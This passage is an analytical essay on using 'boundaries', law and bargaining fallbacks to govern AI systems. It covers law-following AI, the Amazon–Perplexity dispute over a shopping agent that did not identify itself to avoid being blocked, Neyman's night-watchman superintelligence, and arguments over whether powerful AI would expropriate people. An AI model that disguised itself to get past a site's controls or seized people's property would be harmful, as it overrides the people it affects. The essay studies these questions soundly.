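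Clean air and water, which Dalrymple would specify separately, raise a similar question. Whoever writes the specification has to choose how clean is clean enough, and each stricter level further restricts somebody's use of a factory, a stove or a car. Dalrymple's aim of ensuring only survival makes this choice much easier. The level of soot at which people can no longer live in a place is much higher than the levels residents and factory owners usually argue about, and scientists can estimate it without judging what anyone's comfort is worth.

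### When the judgment is easy

Nearly everyone agrees that people should be safe from stabbing and poisoning. That agreement is most of what a developer needs, but acting on it can still impose large burdens, depending on what the system is supposed to do about boundaries. If it only has to avoid stabbing people itself, the rule restrains the system and whoever wanted it to stab someone, and hardly anyone would object. But Dalrymple's aim of defending people's boundaries would also mean restraining other people. People who agree that nobody may stab anyone can still disagree about how many cameras, searches or arrests are acceptable to prevent it. The case for boundaries would be stronger if its defenders asked only that the system not violate boundaries itself, and treated protecting people from each other as a separate question.

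Consent creates exceptions even to the easiest prohibitions. Dalrymple points out that an overzealous protector would keep a surgeon's knife from a patient who wanted a tumour removed. He would like what he calls boundary protocols, rules that let a person open a boundary for a particular purpose. He attributes the idea to Critch and thinks it would be strictly better than plain boundaries, but in February 2024 he did not yet see how to work out the mathematical details.

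Protocols of this kind suit surgery because one person holds the boundary and can open it. They are much less useful for air. Requiring consent from everyone whose lungs a stove affects would let any one of them block its use, while requiring none would protect no one from the smoke. Someone has to decide whose consent a given change requires, which is another assignment. Small exposures raise the same problem. Commenting on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Evan Miyazono asked whether the carbon dioxide in his breath is acceptable. He also asked whether euthanasia must always violate a boundary if bodily boundaries are defined by the continuation of life.

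In the longer term, Dalrymple wants to go beyond survival and formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He borrows this division from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. Survival does little to settle what counts as disrespect or exclusion, so the near-universal agreement on survival would not extend to those rules.

### Using the law as it stands

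Miyazono accepts that someone may have to choose among several possible boundaries for property. Since legislators and courts have already made many of these choices, he suggests building AI systems to match the boundaries the law now protects. Such systems would also be easier to deploy, because nobody would have to change the law to fit boundaries derived from a theory.

In 2025, O'Keefe and other legal scholars developed a similar idea in more detail, which they called "law-following AI". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which assesses the proposal, states its central rule, that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve the people they work for. The argument draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A human agent has an independent duty to obey the law, which stops employers from profiting by hiring someone to do harm.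 O'Keefe and colleagues fear that employers could profit this way by using AI agents that had no such duty.

In the garden example, a builder's system would refuse to exceed the local height limit, whatever the homeowner wanted. But the reason for the rule already depends on who owns the light, because that determines whether the homeowner is profiting by harming the neighbour or simply using what is theirs. A system that follows the law takes the answer from whichever state the house is in. A defender can reply that the law should settle this, since people can vote out legislators and appeal against judges' decisions, but have few ways to contest a choice that a developer has hidden in a system's training. This seems right, and it is a strong reason to prefer law to a private list of boundaries, but it is a political reason and has less force where people cannot vote or where courts are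 corrupt.

Existing law may also have different effects when AI systems act under it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful to society when AI systems take them with superhuman intellect, speed or scale. For example, large numbers of sophisticated agents could learn to get around rules against financial market manipulation. Legislators often permit something because few people will do it or because it takes them a long time. If software can do it a million times a day, the same statute imposes a much larger loss on the other party. A developer who keeps the old rule then changes the balance between the parties without any amendment to the law.

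Lawmakers can respond, but they may be slow. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naïve to assume that the legal order will adapt itself to superintelligence. It also treats whether and why AI agents should obey the law as an open question. Anyone who adopts current law as a default therefore needs a plan for cases the law does not yet cover.

### Whose website is it?

Courts in California are now dealing with one of those cases. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user, including on Amazon. The shopper wants the assistant to use an account they regard as theirs, but Amazon regards the store as its own and wants the assistant kept out. If the assistant stays out, the shopper loses a helper and Perplexity loses part of its product. If it comes in, Amazon loses some control over its store, and also some advertising because AI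 agents "don't have eyeballs", as Perplexity put it in a remark quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into its websites. Days later Amazon sued under federal and state anti-hacking laws. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which Amazon called Perplexity an intruder whose "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick". In March 2026 the trial judge found that Amazon would probably win and ordered Perplexity to keep its AI assistant out. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts with the shopper's permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

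In 2016, the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had favoured website owners in a dispute between Facebook and a company called Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under that ruling, a platform could revoke another company's access even where users had willingly shared their passwords. So until August 2026, an AI agent that followed the law cautiously would probably have left the site when Amazon told it to.

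On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that the shopper, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers. He began with the fact that Comet runs on the shopper's own machine. The assistant takes pictures of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The 2016 case did not settle the point, because the judges had assumed without discussion that Power Ventures gained access.

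This resembles the physical-invasion test, since the court asked who had entered the computer. But the judges also relied on reasons that could not be found by measuring the traffic between the machines. The hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so they read any doubt in the defendant's favour, and they worried that Amazon's reading might turn ordinary shoppers into accomplices to a crime. On the public interest, they added that an order against Perplexity would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

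The route the data takes may matter a great deal in later cases. Judge Smith left open whether Perplexity itself would be entering if it controlled the assistant more closely. If another company ran the same assistant from its own servers, a court might decide that the company was entering, even though the shopper would get the same goods and Amazon would lose the same advertising.

The opinion also left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court turned down a further request from Amazon on 10 September. After that, Amazon relied more on those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Amazon filed an amended complaint and blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying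 that an unauthorised AI agent breached conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to.

The case is ongoing. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a federal judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). At a hearing in November, the judge had also indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

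This would be hard for a law-following shopping agent to act on. The August opinion suggests that the agent's developer does not commit a computer crime by letting it shop, but Amazon's terms forbid it to enter the site. Breaking a contract is usually not a crime, so the developer has to decide whether "follow the law" includes keeping every promise in the terms the user clicked through. If it does, Amazon can draw the boundary by editing a web page, even though it is one of the two parties to the dispute.

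The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to have its assistant send a label identifying it to Amazon as an AI agent. The label would have let Amazon block the assistant easily. Most people would want AI agents to identify themselves, and Amazon's request for openness is reasonable. But a rule requiring this gives websites a veto over agents unless another rule limits what websites may do with the information.

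Both sides also use comparisons that assume their own conclusions. Perplexity likens its assistant to a browser that fills in the shopper's address at checkout, which would make the visit the shopper's own. According to Constantin, Amazon told Bloomberg that shopping agents are like food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. An AI agent looks a little like both a shopper with a better browser and a business that brings customers to a restaurant, and the judges thought that no existing case fitted perfectly.

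Some companies have made deals without waiting for the courts. Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse* reports that Meta has formed partnerships with Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy, while Amazon has stayed out and promotes its own assistant. This fits the earlier evidence that companies trade rights they hold as financial assets more readily than people trade things they own to use. An individual shopper who wants to use Muse on Amazon cannot realistically negotiate with Amazon.

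### Housing and children

The proposed defaults do not easily settle conflicts within families and towns either. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) discusses how to treat agents with very different values, including an imaginary AI that loves paperclips. He defends an ethic that does not regard law-abiding, cooperative paperclip lovers as a major problem. Several readers discussed whether boundaries could support such an ethic, and one who writes as tailcalled raised objections close to Coase's.

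One of them is nearly the garden case. People who oppose dense housing sometimes argue that taller buildings will block their sunlight. The commenter agrees, but thinks that stopping the buildings is counterproductive and that liberal societies already respect some boundaries too much. Someone who needs a flat would probably agree with the commenter, but a neighbour whose garden needs the light might not. The rule "respect boundaries" does not by itself settle how much sunlight should be given up for housing.

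The commenter's example of children is more difficult. It is plainly wrong for parents to sexually abuse a child, but parents also decide what children eat, make them go to school and have them vaccinated. A child may resist all of these, and a vaccination even breaks the skin. A system that looked only for boundary crossings without consent would have trouble telling abuse from ordinary care. Lakin's sovereignty default is little help, because young children have not made the agreements that would add to it. Survival is not enough either, since many children survive abuse. Existing law distinguishes the cases, and a developer would be wise to rely on it here, but the law gives parents, schools and doctors different powers in different countries.

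The commenter thinks people distinguish abuse from vaccination by the harm abuse does, and calls society's way of deciding what counts as harm a political mess that an AI system might not improve. This seems too gloomy about abuse, because almost everyone reaches the same answer however they define harm. It is more convincing about diet, schooling or medical treatment, because applying Richens and colleagues' definition to these requires first deciding what care a child should get by default, and parents disagree about that.

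If an AI helps whoever suffers a boundary violation, people also have a reason to describe whatever they want as a boundary. In its complaint, Amazon already describes a dispute about shopping software as a break-in, and Perplexity responds by appealing to the rights of internet users. Both may be sincere, but a system that took either description at face value would reward whichever side complained first or most skilfully. It would therefore need some way to reject claims, and its developer would have to choose the grounds.

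Another reader defended liberalism as the best known way to handle competing interests short of war, and asked whether tailcalled had anything better. In reply, tailcalled suggested that the parties could negotiate to each get as much of what they wanted as possible, and later leaned towards keeping a liberal society but giving AI systems a narrower role than enforcing all of its boundaries.

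## Boundaries as the fallback in bargaining, from Critch to the night-watchman proposals of 2025 and 2026

If the homeowner and the neighbour negotiated over the wall, as tailcalled suggested for conflicts in general, nobody else would have to decide how much the sunlight matters. But negotiators compare every offer with what they would get by refusing it. The neighbour can easily turn down a low offer if she keeps her sun when the talks fail, but she is in a much weaker position if the wall goes up anyway. Economists call what each party gets when bargaining fails the disagreement point. It is also called the fallback position or, among negotiators, the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement).

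Critch (2022) proposed in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that boundaries could determine the fallback in bargaining. The proposal does not depend on the infiltration measure, which Critch published later that year, so it could work even though the measure cannot settle the garden dispute.

### Why bargaining needs a fallback

When people deal with each other repeatedly, or can make binding commitments, game theory usually allows a great many possible outcomes. Bargaining theorists try to pick out one of them. A well-known method is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Suppose an agreement gives the two parties utilities u₁ and u₂, and without one they would get d₁ and d₂. The solution is the agreement that maximises

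(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

among those that leave neither party worse off than the fallback. Each bracket is one party's gain from agreeing. A party with a low fallback has weak bargaining power and can expect to get less, as *Bargaining problems* points out.

The formula needs d₁ and d₂ because utility has no natural zero. Under the standard axioms, one can double all of a person's utility numbers, or add a hundred to each, and still describe the same preferences. Doubling u₁ and d₁ doubles the product for every agreement, so the same agreement comes out best. Adding a hundred to both leaves u₁ − d₁ unchanged, but if the formula left out the fallbacks, the extra hundred could change which agreement comes out best. Critch complains that utility theory has no standard way to choose the fallbacks.

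The case of the doctor and the confectioner shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that one day a consultation is worth 60 to the doctor and running the machine is worth 40 to the confectioner, but only one of the two can go ahead. They can pay each other, and a unit of money is worth the same to both. If the doctor holds the right, the fallback is (60, 0), with the doctor's payoff first. The confectioner would pay at most 40 to run the machine, less than the 60 the doctor would lose, so the result is also (60, 0).

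If the confectioner holds the right, the fallback is (0, 40). The doctor can pay the confectioner p to keep the machine off. The doctor gains 60 − p and the confectioner gains p − 40, and the product of these gains is greatest when p is 50. Each gains 10, and the result is (10, 50).

The doctor consults under either assignment, as Coase's third claim predicts, but ends up with 60 under one and 10 under the other. Bargaining adds at most 20 to the total here, while the assignment moves 50 between the neighbours.

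The example relies on money having the same value to both parties however much changes hands. In the comments on Critch's post, John Wentworth defended this kind of assumption for stakes small enough that utility rises roughly in line with money. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that it fails for the games that matter most, such as superintelligent systems deciding what to do with the resources of space. The parties might then be unable to compensate each other as easily, and the assignment could affect what happens as well as who benefits.

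### A place to walk away to

The example also assumes that the fallback stays fixed while the neighbours talk. Suppose the confectioner holds the right, but the doctor can hammer on the party wall and spoil half of the confectioner's work without losing anything himself. If the doctor can credibly threaten to do this unless they agree, the confectioner's fallback drops from 40 to 20.

| Who holds the right | Fallback (doctor, confectioner) | After bargaining |
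|---|---|---|
| The doctor | (60, 0) | (60, 0) |
| The confectioner | (0, 40) | (10, 50) |
| The confectioner, but the doctor can retaliate | (0, 20) | (20, 40) |

The threat earns the doctor an extra 10 even though he never picks up the hammer. Critch notes that Nash wrote about this limitation in 1953, three years after proposing the solution. A fallback gives people a definite minimum to accept only if something protects it from what happens in the negotiation. For many people, their home provides this protection. Norms such as "mind your own business" and "don't threaten to attack people" mean that someone who dislikes an offer can go home and be no worse off than before.

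Boundaries are worth having because they make threats less profitable, and the parties can use them without agreeing on whether they are fair. They also limit what a more skilled negotiator can take. If the confectioner holds the right and negotiates well enough to get three quarters of the gain, the doctor still ends up with 5. The confectioner's skill gains nothing if the doctor holds the right and understands the deal.

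Going home helps the doctor and the confectioner less, because both are already on their own premises and the noise passes between them. For cases where the fallback is unclear, Critch suggests three questions. Is there a physical boundary strong enough for each party to withdraw behind? If not, does a social convention protect one? If there is no convention either, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which party they would be?

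The party wall is a physical boundary, but it does not stop the noise, and the neighbours disagree about convention. Critch does not apply the third question to a dispute like this, but we can try it with the numbers above. Suppose each person has an even chance of being the doctor or the confectioner. If they can bargain freely afterwards, both assignments give an average of 30. A cautious person would give the right to the confectioner, because the resulting (10, 50) is a smaller gamble than (60, 0). If they cannot bargain at all, the choice is between (60, 0) and (0, 40), and anyone would give the right to the doctor.

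The veil of ignorance therefore gives an answer only to someone who knows what both activities are worth and how easily the neighbours can trade. It also depends on a moral judgment, though an attractive one, that both people's interests are equally important.

Critch's own example of a high-stakes negotiation is war, which usually involves violating an existing boundary and disputing where the new ones will go. The boundary is then part of what the parties are bargaining over, so they cannot both treat it as the fallback. The commenter Vladimir Nesov describes a ladder of bargains. If the parties cannot agree while respecting one set of boundaries, the conflict escalates and they bargain again, one rung down, behind a tighter set. In his view, what happens at the bottom of the ladder affects every bargain above it.

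### A superintelligent night watchman

A sufficiently powerful AI system could protect fallbacks between countries, which no government can reliably do now. In July 2025, Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, proposed such a system in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The name comes from the night-watchman state, the minimal government that Nozick popularised. Neyman later learned that Dalrymple and Eric Drexler had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022.

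The proposal assumes that developers have learned to build AI systems they can trust, but that the United States and China are still racing to build the first superintelligent one. The two countries would instead jointly build a system to keep the peace. It would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism but leave ordinary murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed and, if Russia ignored the warning, destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. It would also stop anyone from building a comparably powerful system that might overrule it, while improving itself so that other AI systems could safely become more capable.

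Several of these duties are boundary assignments, because they determine which of two conflicting claims must yield. Others determine who will make such assignments later. The table classifies the duties on Neyman's list in this way.

| Part of the proposal | What it decides | Who has to give way |
|---|---|---|
| No invasions | Control of territory does not change by force | Governments that would redraw borders by force |
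| A possible exception for Taiwan | China may act there | The people of Taiwan who oppose this |
| No early claims to space | Nobody may take large parts of it yet | Whoever could get there first |
| No underhanded bargaining | Some kinds of pressure are off limits | Whoever could have used them |
| No rival superintelligence | The watchman stays strongest | Developers and countries that want their own |
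| Rules for interpretation and amendment | Who settles later conflicts | Depends on the people or method chosen |

Neyman would prefer that China not invade Taiwan, but suggests that China might not sign the treaty without an explicit exception. Most of the harm from this compromise between the great powers would fall on the people of Taiwan. In another version, a Chinese watchman would oversee the United States and its allies, and an American one would oversee everyone else. Neyman acknowledges that this doesn't settle what happens if the two watchmen disagree about Taiwan.

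Neyman imagines that in 1700 England signed a treaty giving each of the other major powers part of Canada in return for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Neyman argues that people today should regard that treaty as illegitimate, because those governments did not speak for future people and did not understand what they were giving up. The watchman would likewise stop Singapore from sending probes to colonise a vast region of space that it had bought with money or resources on Earth. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the claim to space would be inalienable for now.

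One commenter considers this precaution unnecessary and expects that people would by now ignore such a treaty, pointing out that Spain and Portugal often renegotiated their own division of the non-Christian world while other countries mostly ignored it. *Carving up the future* draws the opposite lesson from the same treaty. Spain and Portugal agreed on a line within fifteen months of Columbus's return, with no maps of the lands they were dividing, and people in Brazil still speak Portuguese. The two points are compatible, because a hasty line can fail to bind rival empires and still determine what happens to the people who live behind it.

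The ban on underhanded bargaining is meant to cover extortion. In Neyman's example, the United States threatens to publish pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. A commenter objects that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage over the other side.

The confectioner's machine shows why the line is hard to draw. A confectioner who has a right to make noise and earns 40 from the machine can reasonably ask the doctor for 50 to switch it off. Another confectioner might have the same right but no use for the machine, and buy it only to demand payment. If the doctor believes this confectioner will run it, the fallback leaves both with 0, and an equal split gives each of them 30. If a rule forbids the threat, the doctor keeps all 60. To apply that rule, a watchman would have to determine why the confectioner wanted the machine, and someone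 would have to specify which reasons are acceptable.

### If war is no longer the last resort

Neyman expects the great powers to settle such questions by negotiation, and compares the task to writing the United States Constitution. The states disagreed sharply about the slave trade and about how many representatives each should have, but they compromised because almost any union was better for them than none. Neyman thinks a war or an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would be so bad that every major power would prefer many different rules for the watchman to either outcome, and that AI could help them find one.

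This is a good argument that some agreement is possible. But when many agreements are better than none, the parties still have to choose among them, and their fallbacks affect which one they choose. The constitutional comparison is also awkward because the states compromised over the slave trade at a convention where enslaved people had no seat.

One comment on the proposal raises the same difficulty in bargaining terms. Today, countries negotiate knowing they can go to war as a last resort. If the watchman bans war, the fallback that replaces it matters a great deal, because any later negotiation, including one about retiring the watchman, will start from there.

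Suppose two countries dispute a resource worth 100. The stronger would win a war with probability 0.8, and fighting would cost each side 20. War has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 for the stronger country and 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 for the weaker one. Peace saves 40 in total, which they split equally.

| What happens if talks fail | Fallback (stronger, weaker) | After bargaining |
|---|---|---|
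| War | (60, 0) | (80, 20) |
| The stronger country keeps the resource | (100, 0) | (100, 0) |
| The weaker country keeps it | (0, 100) | (0, 100) |
| Nobody may use it | (0, 0) | (50, 50) |

A ban on war does not settle which of the last three rows applies. The commenter thinks it is probably reasonable to use present property rights without war as the fallback on Earth. Space has no present owners, so somebody would have to choose a fallback there. Leaving it unused until everyone agrees is not neutral, because it gives each party an equal veto. If the parties are countries, one with six million people has as much bargaining power as one with a billion.

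The stronger country in the example also has a reason to reject any watchman that leaves it with less than 80, unless it gains enough elsewhere. The commenter accepts that the benefits of peace may make up the difference. But the powers might then have to answer some very hard questions before they build the system, and much of the appeal of a night watchman is that it lets people postpone those questions. This objection seems right about space and Taiwan. It matters less for bioterrorism, because hardly any government wants the freedom to release a plague as a bargaining chip.

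Neyman expects disputes about what the rules mean and suggests several ways to resolve them. A panel of people could decide, perhaps with help from AI, or the watchman could simulate a panel and predict what it would agree on. The watchman could also work out a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by each one's power. This bargain would itself need a fallback, and it gives little weight to anyone without an army.

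Neyman would require a consensus of the major powers to amend the rules. The rules would not name those powers, so that the United States and China do not keep a permanent veto after their power has declined. A consensus requirement makes the existing rules the fallback, so any major power that the first version favours can refuse to change it.

### Watchmen on the way to other stars

*A nightwatchman on every probe*, published by the research organisation Forethought on 26 August 2026, extends the idea beyond the solar system. Every probe that leaves would have to carry a superintelligent watchman, which would remain the strongest force in the new colony. It would enforce a short universal code: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical amounts of suffering. It would also stop the colony from launching probes without watchmen of their own.

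Forethought wants the watchmen on site because distance makes punishment too slow. If one civilisation conquered an occupied galaxy, nearby galaxies might not find out for millions of years. Distance also makes trade difficult. Suppose Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to use some resources for the other's purposes. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his promise for two million years before he finds out. A watchman in each place could enforce the contract, which would remove much of the transaction costs.

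The code protects property rights but does not determine who gets which star. Forethought leaves open how people would choose the prohibitions and who would vote on them, and describes the watchmen as a platform for many possible systems of government. Waiting until people have reflected carefully, as Forethought recommends, would help. But the first assignment of stars could last an extremely long time, because as the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually be unable to receive any message from the centre, including an amendment.

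Forethought regards the proposal as a lock-in event, a choice that later generations may be unable to reverse. It would probably oppose the watchmen if nobody could guarantee that they would enforce only the narrow code. Such a guarantee requires a precise code, and even the prohibition on suffering is hard to make precise. The watchman idea appears in a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. A comment on *AI 2040* quotes the supplement as saying that advanced AI might need "non-trivial reflection" to find the exact bounds of torture and slavery, which most people would have thought were among the easiest to draw.

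### Would property survive, and should it?

Present property rights offer little protection as a fallback if advanced AI systems ignore them. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues that AI systems would have a reason to respect them. In AXRP's February 2026 interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he proposes letting AI systems with lasting goals earn wages and own property. These systems would then depend on secure property rights themselves, and would hesitate to undermine them by robbing or killing people.

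Assadi compares people in such a future to the residents of Alaska, whose property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide that property among themselves. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone would then wonder whose property was next and have less reason to work or invest. He cites as a warning Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories, and industrial output fell by 80 percent.

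The interviewer, Daniel Filan, doubts that the comparison holds once people produce nothing useful. He suggests that AI systems could protect everyone who still works and exclude everyone who does not, and that a productive system would have little to fear from that rule. Assadi replies that if AI keeps improving, every system has to expect newer ones to make it obsolete, so none should want a rule that lets the productive take from everyone else. Assadi also asks why, if engineers could keep old AI systems useful by upgrading them, they could not upgrade people too. Filan answers that some upgrades might work on an AI system but not on a human brain. Assadi replies that a digital emulation of a person should be about as easy to upgrade as an AI system.

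Assadi's argument is strongest if there are many AI systems of different abilities and none can be sure of staying ahead. It is much weaker if one system is far stronger than all the others, or if a group can coordinate well enough to rob people and reassure each other. It also better explains why AI systems would not confiscate everything people own than why they would not tax people steadily. The other 49 states do not seize Alaska, but Congress taxes its residents every year, and people do not take this to mean that property rights have collapsed.

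In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion with a different argument. Thompson models a superintelligent system that cares nothing for people and wants zinc they own. To add some numbers, suppose the system would gain 10 by stealing the zinc or 6 by buying it, and would lose 5 if people punished the theft. People would lose 8 from the theft. If they would lose 3 by punishing it, they will punish, so the system buys. If they would lose 12, they will not punish, so the system steals.

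Thompson then makes people progressively weaker. If they cannot punish the system but can move to a rival one, it will limit what it takes so that they stay. If they cannot leave, a patient system will still let them keep enough to go on producing. If the system has no long-term interest in them, they can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, and it may have to pay in advance for anything more. People do worse at each step, as expected when their fallback gets worse. In each case they still have something the system wants, so the model does not cover Filan's worry about people who produce nothing.

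Whether existing property rights should survive is a separate question. The epilogue to *AI 2040* imagines a good future in which people can trade claims to galaxies for assets on Earth, so today's rich end up owning far more of space than everyone else. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, a July 2026 reply, objects that a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and that energy may eventually determine how long someone can live. It points out that making the claims tradable is a design choice. After the Soviet Union fell, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies.

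The reply suggests giving everyone a share of space that they may not sell. Another option is to assign only the nearest thousand light-years now and decide on more distant regions later. The reply acknowledges that a rule against selling would block some trades that both sides wanted. Someone who cares only about total value would probably reject the rule, while someone who cares about a permanent underclass might accept the loss. Coase's theorem gives no reason to prefer either view, because it describes the outcome of trade and does not address whether people should start with equal shares or be free to sell them.

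Waiting also has a drawback, because people who expect a later settlement to reflect bargaining power will spend the intervening years trying to accumulate it. The supplement acknowledges this danger, but the reply argues that the epilogue encourages it by letting people use wealth from before advanced AI to buy so much of space.

### What cheap bargaining would fix

All of this trading becomes easier if AI agents can negotiate for people. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026) expect such agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically by searching, negotiating and buying for their users, who accept somewhat worse decisions in exchange for less effort. According to the paper, how sellers respond depends partly on whether the agents work within one platform or across several. Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the same issue.

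The clearest benefit would be less waste. If the confectioner holds the right and the neighbours cannot bargain, the machine runs and the day is worth 40, but if they could bargain easily, the doctor would consult and the day would be worth 60. Agents could bargain over thousands of small conflicts that people now think aren't worth discussing. In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent sees a high price for entering the street where a child has asthma, and either pays the residents or takes another route.

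Agents would also help large groups, like the thousand owners of Guidacres, though perhaps less than Krier hopes. He suggests that homeowners facing a developer could each privately enter the lowest price they would accept. Software would turn these into a single offer, and everyone would receive the same price if the developer accepted it. Krier says nobody would gain by exaggerating, but that is doubtful if everyone has to agree. Suppose nine owners would accept $10,000 and the tenth wants $20,000. A common price has to be at least $20,000, so the tenth owner can raise it by asking for $25,000, at the risk of losing the sale. The group could prevent this by letting a majority overrule the tenth owner, but that owner would then lose the right to refuse.

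Krier also suggests taxing people on whatever price they claim. This would discourage exaggeration, but it would also tax people more for honestly valuing their homes highly.

Easier bargaining would not decide who starts with which rights. Krier says so directly, and calls the choice between a right to make noise and a right to quiet "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He accepts that wealth and the endowment effect can influence where a right ends up, and leaves open whether an agent should correct for the endowment effect or represent its user as they are. He would start from the rights that existing law recognises and change them through democratic politics, with one vote per person on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. This sensibly leaves the initial assignment of rights to voters and courts.

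One reader of the essay on the Cosmos Institute's site worried that people with more powerful agents could cheat the payment system and get away with it, which would favour the rich. A fixed fallback lets the doctor refuse a bad deal, but it doesn't protect him from one he has misunderstood. Another reader pointed out that it can be useful for things to take effort. Employers learned something from a job application when applying took effort, but they learn much less now that AI can send hundreds of tailored CVs. Krier himself excludes catastrophes from bargaining and leaves it to the state to stop someone who wants to release a deadly virus.

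Bargaining also does nothing for people who are left out of it, and leaving them out can change the outcome as well as who pays. Suppose the consultation is worth 30 to the doctor, the machine is worth 40 to the confectioner, and an invalid lady next door would pay 15 for quiet. If the two men bargain alone, the machine runs whichever of them holds the right. If she joins them, she and the doctor together value quiet at 45, so the machine would stop if negotiating cost little enough. An agent that bargained perfectly for each man would still reach the wrong outcome by Coase's own standard if nobody had counted the lady's 15.

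An AI agent could find and include the lady next door quite easily. Including future people would be harder because they have no preferences to report yet, and someone would have to decide whether digital minds count at all. One of Krier's readers complained that they were left out. A commenter on the plan to assign distant regions of space in later rounds raised the opposite concern, that people could easily break the process by copying themselves. The plan's author suggested treating all the copies as one person, which would remove the advantage but might leave each copy with only a fraction of what anyone else could receive.
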